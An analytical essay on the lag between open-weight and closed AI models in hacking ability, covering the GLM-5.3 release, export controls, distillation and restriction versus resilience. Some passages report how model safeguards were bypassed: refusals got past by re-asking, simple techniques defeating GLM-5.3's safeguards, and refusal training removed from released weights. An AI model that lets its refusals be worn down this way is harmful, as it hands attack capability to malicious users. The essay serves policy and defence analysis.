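| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | The best available each day | 4 months on average, 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
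| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out, which is why Kimi's rose from 64 days to 93 in a month. Raschka gives no margin of error. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

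Epoch AI repeats this kind of comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May. To allow for uncertainty, it resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates each model's score. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This generous test gives an average lag of four months. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's.

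CAISI's method resembles the scoring of a school exam in which some questions are harder than others. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the scale CAISI uses to report ability. This gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, DeepSeek would solve it about 22% of the time.

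The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, so developers had less chance to train for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a shorter lag on public tests (4 to 6 months) than on private ones (8 to 10 months). Raschka's estimate of two or three months is therefore probably too short as a measure of practical ability.

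Leading developers also have models they haven't released, so the true lag behind the best existing model is longer. But the extra time helps defenders only if the developer warns them or gives them access. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments set up ways for large developers to share such information.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly, from 3 months to 4. Defenders planning for hacking today should probably expect a lag of about half a year but prepare for a shorter one.

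A model with a low average score can also succeed occasionally. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker with a downloaded model can keep trying, because no developer can close their account.

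### Why nobody can recall released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up the controls it would have if the model ran only on its own servers. People can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private computers, and deleting the original download doesn't affect the copies.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem, because someone with the weights can often train the refusals away. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

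Open weights also have benefits, and AISI lists several. A hospital could run a model without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can study how the model works. No company can later change or withdraw the model, so honest users can keep relying on it, but so can attackers.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The 2026 releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are an example of a buffer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws, on 14 August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published them under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. The buffer lasted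 a little under five months, and Z.ai's delay made up about a tenth of it.

Defenders used the time to look for flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 in important software, though this count doesn't measure how many users were protected by the end of August. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but UK AISI and CAISI had similarly found that the safeguards of another model, Kimi K3, didn't prevent it from attempting attacks.

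It is less certain that GLM-5.3 had fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry estimated that it matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. That means January or February if we count back from the release of the weights, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or March or April if we count back from the estimate's publication in October. Measured by equal ability, the buffer could therefore have been longer than five months. For a defender, though, whether the model can do serious damage matters more than whether it equals Mythos Preview.

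GLM-5.3 seems to have passed that point for at least one kind of attack. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore have to deliver published fixes faster, and a longer restriction on Mythos wouldn't have sped up that delivery.

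### Chip export controls

A government can also try to lengthen the lag by limiting which countries get advanced chips. Whether this works depends on the aim, and Toner told Wiblin in an interview that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about what the American controls are for.

Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. An example of a frontier target is keeping another country from building the world's most capable model. Building one may take clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which a government has a reasonable chance of controlling. An example of a fixed-capability target is keeping terrorists from ever having a model that can help make a known virus. The computing power such a model requires falls every year, and no export control will stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

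A large gap in computing power hasn't produced an equally large gap in performance. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

General progress in algorithms probably can't explain all of that. A study that Pilz and colleagues cite found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. At that rate, six months would save a little over a third, while Moonshot apparently saved about 90%. Algorithms for language models may improve faster, Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models, or Kimi may be better at benchmarks than at practical work. Epoch AI also calls its figure for GPT-5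 speculative.

Chips still matter after training, because a company with fewer of them can serve fewer users and run fewer experiments. A control that barely changes the lag could still limit how widely a country uses AI.

Smuggling and renting both weaken a ban on chip sales. Smugglers can get some chips across a border, but it would be hard to hide enough for one of the world's largest clusters. Renting is harder to stop with an export ban because the chips stay in a legal data centre abroad, and only the customer's instructions and results cross the border. Renting could also happen on a large scale. Toner told 80,000 Hours about reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next-generation chips.

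The US rule of 19 November 2026 extends the controls to remote access, but it is too recent for its effect to show in the measured lag. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so that model's short lag reflects the computing power Moonshot had before the rule. If the rule is effective, Moonshot's next major models should arrive later or fall further behind.

### Copying a model across a country block

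AI companies can refuse to serve whole countries, but scientists in China used ChatGPT heavily despite such a block. A rival developer has an even stronger reason to get around a block. It can send a closed model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The new model can acquire some of the original's skills for much less money, without including the original's weights.

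One company with enough accounts, opened under false details or bought from an intermediary, can collect a restricted model's answers, train a new model on them, and publish it for millions of people to use. Closing the accounts afterwards doesn't remove what the new model has learned. Developers can look for accounts that send unusually many or unusually systematic questions, though a careful copier will spread the questions over many accounts.

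The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. A model trained on another model's answers would probably learn little about hacking if the original's safeguards blocked answers on that subject. But the results would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking skills than Z.ai did, so they are weak evidence of copying.

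If the explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model also keep the most dangerous skills out of its copies. But they can't stop a developer from teaching a model those skills directly, as Z.ai did.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public. This makes sense because no export rule could take back a model that people around the world have downloaded. A government that wants to control such a model has to act before the developer publishes it.

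### Restriction or resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for lasting restriction. It says AI may soon make it much easier to release a new disease or shut down a power grid. Some groups would try, it argues, society can't reliably stop them, and one success could be catastrophic. As Toner describes the proposal, governments should therefore keep dangerous models away from such groups by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building in safeguards.

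Toner accepts the description of the danger but rejects indefinite restriction as the answer. A nuclear weapon takes a lot of enriched uranium, so inspectors know what to look for. Toner imagines the required amount falling until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, and would still miss people. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would similarly become more intrusive and less effective each year.

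The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that even nuclear non-proliferation, which had a physical bottleneck in uranium, took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that inspectors can't detect misuse of a model running on someone's own hardware.

The alternative is to make attacks do less harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the damage expected once a capability has spread to a given extent. Toner's examples include helping power and water companies rebuild their security, checking who orders synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these would also help against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, so the money isn't wasted if the forecast about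 AI is wrong.

The two sides are closer than they sound, and disagree mainly over whether a government should plan for the restriction to end. Toner favours delaying open releases to gain time, and says that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, and doesn't apply the argument for adaptation to the danger of AI systems escaping human control.

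Access restrictions in cybersecurity should be expected to be temporary, but they can still be useful. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concluded in June that it was too late to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. That was premature, because AISI found that the best open-weight model at the time matched closed models from February or earlier. Defenders still had about two months before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

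Toner considers biology the hardest case because defences there take so long to build. Pilz and colleagues also warn that attack may be much easier than defence in biology, so even a better model might not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to make. Lasting restriction is therefore more attractive in biology, but falling training costs still make it hard to maintain.

The case for restriction would be stronger if the lag on private tests grew after the November chip rule, or if open-weight developers agreed to leave dangerous biological skills out of their models and succeeded. Either would suggest that a restriction can last for years. The case would also be stronger if some step in making a biological weapon were shown to depend on a material or machine that governments can track as they track uranium.

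The case for resilience would be stronger if defenders regularly finished their work before open-weight models caught up. The most useful evidence would be the share of serious flaws that users had patched before a capable open-weight model became available, and whether successful attacks then rose faster than their earlier trend. GLM-5.3 makes it possible to start collecting both. In biology, a few years without an attack would prove little, because attacks are so rare that we would expect such years anyway. A better test is an exercise that measures how quickly health authorities can detect an unfamiliar disease and get protective equipment to the people who need it.
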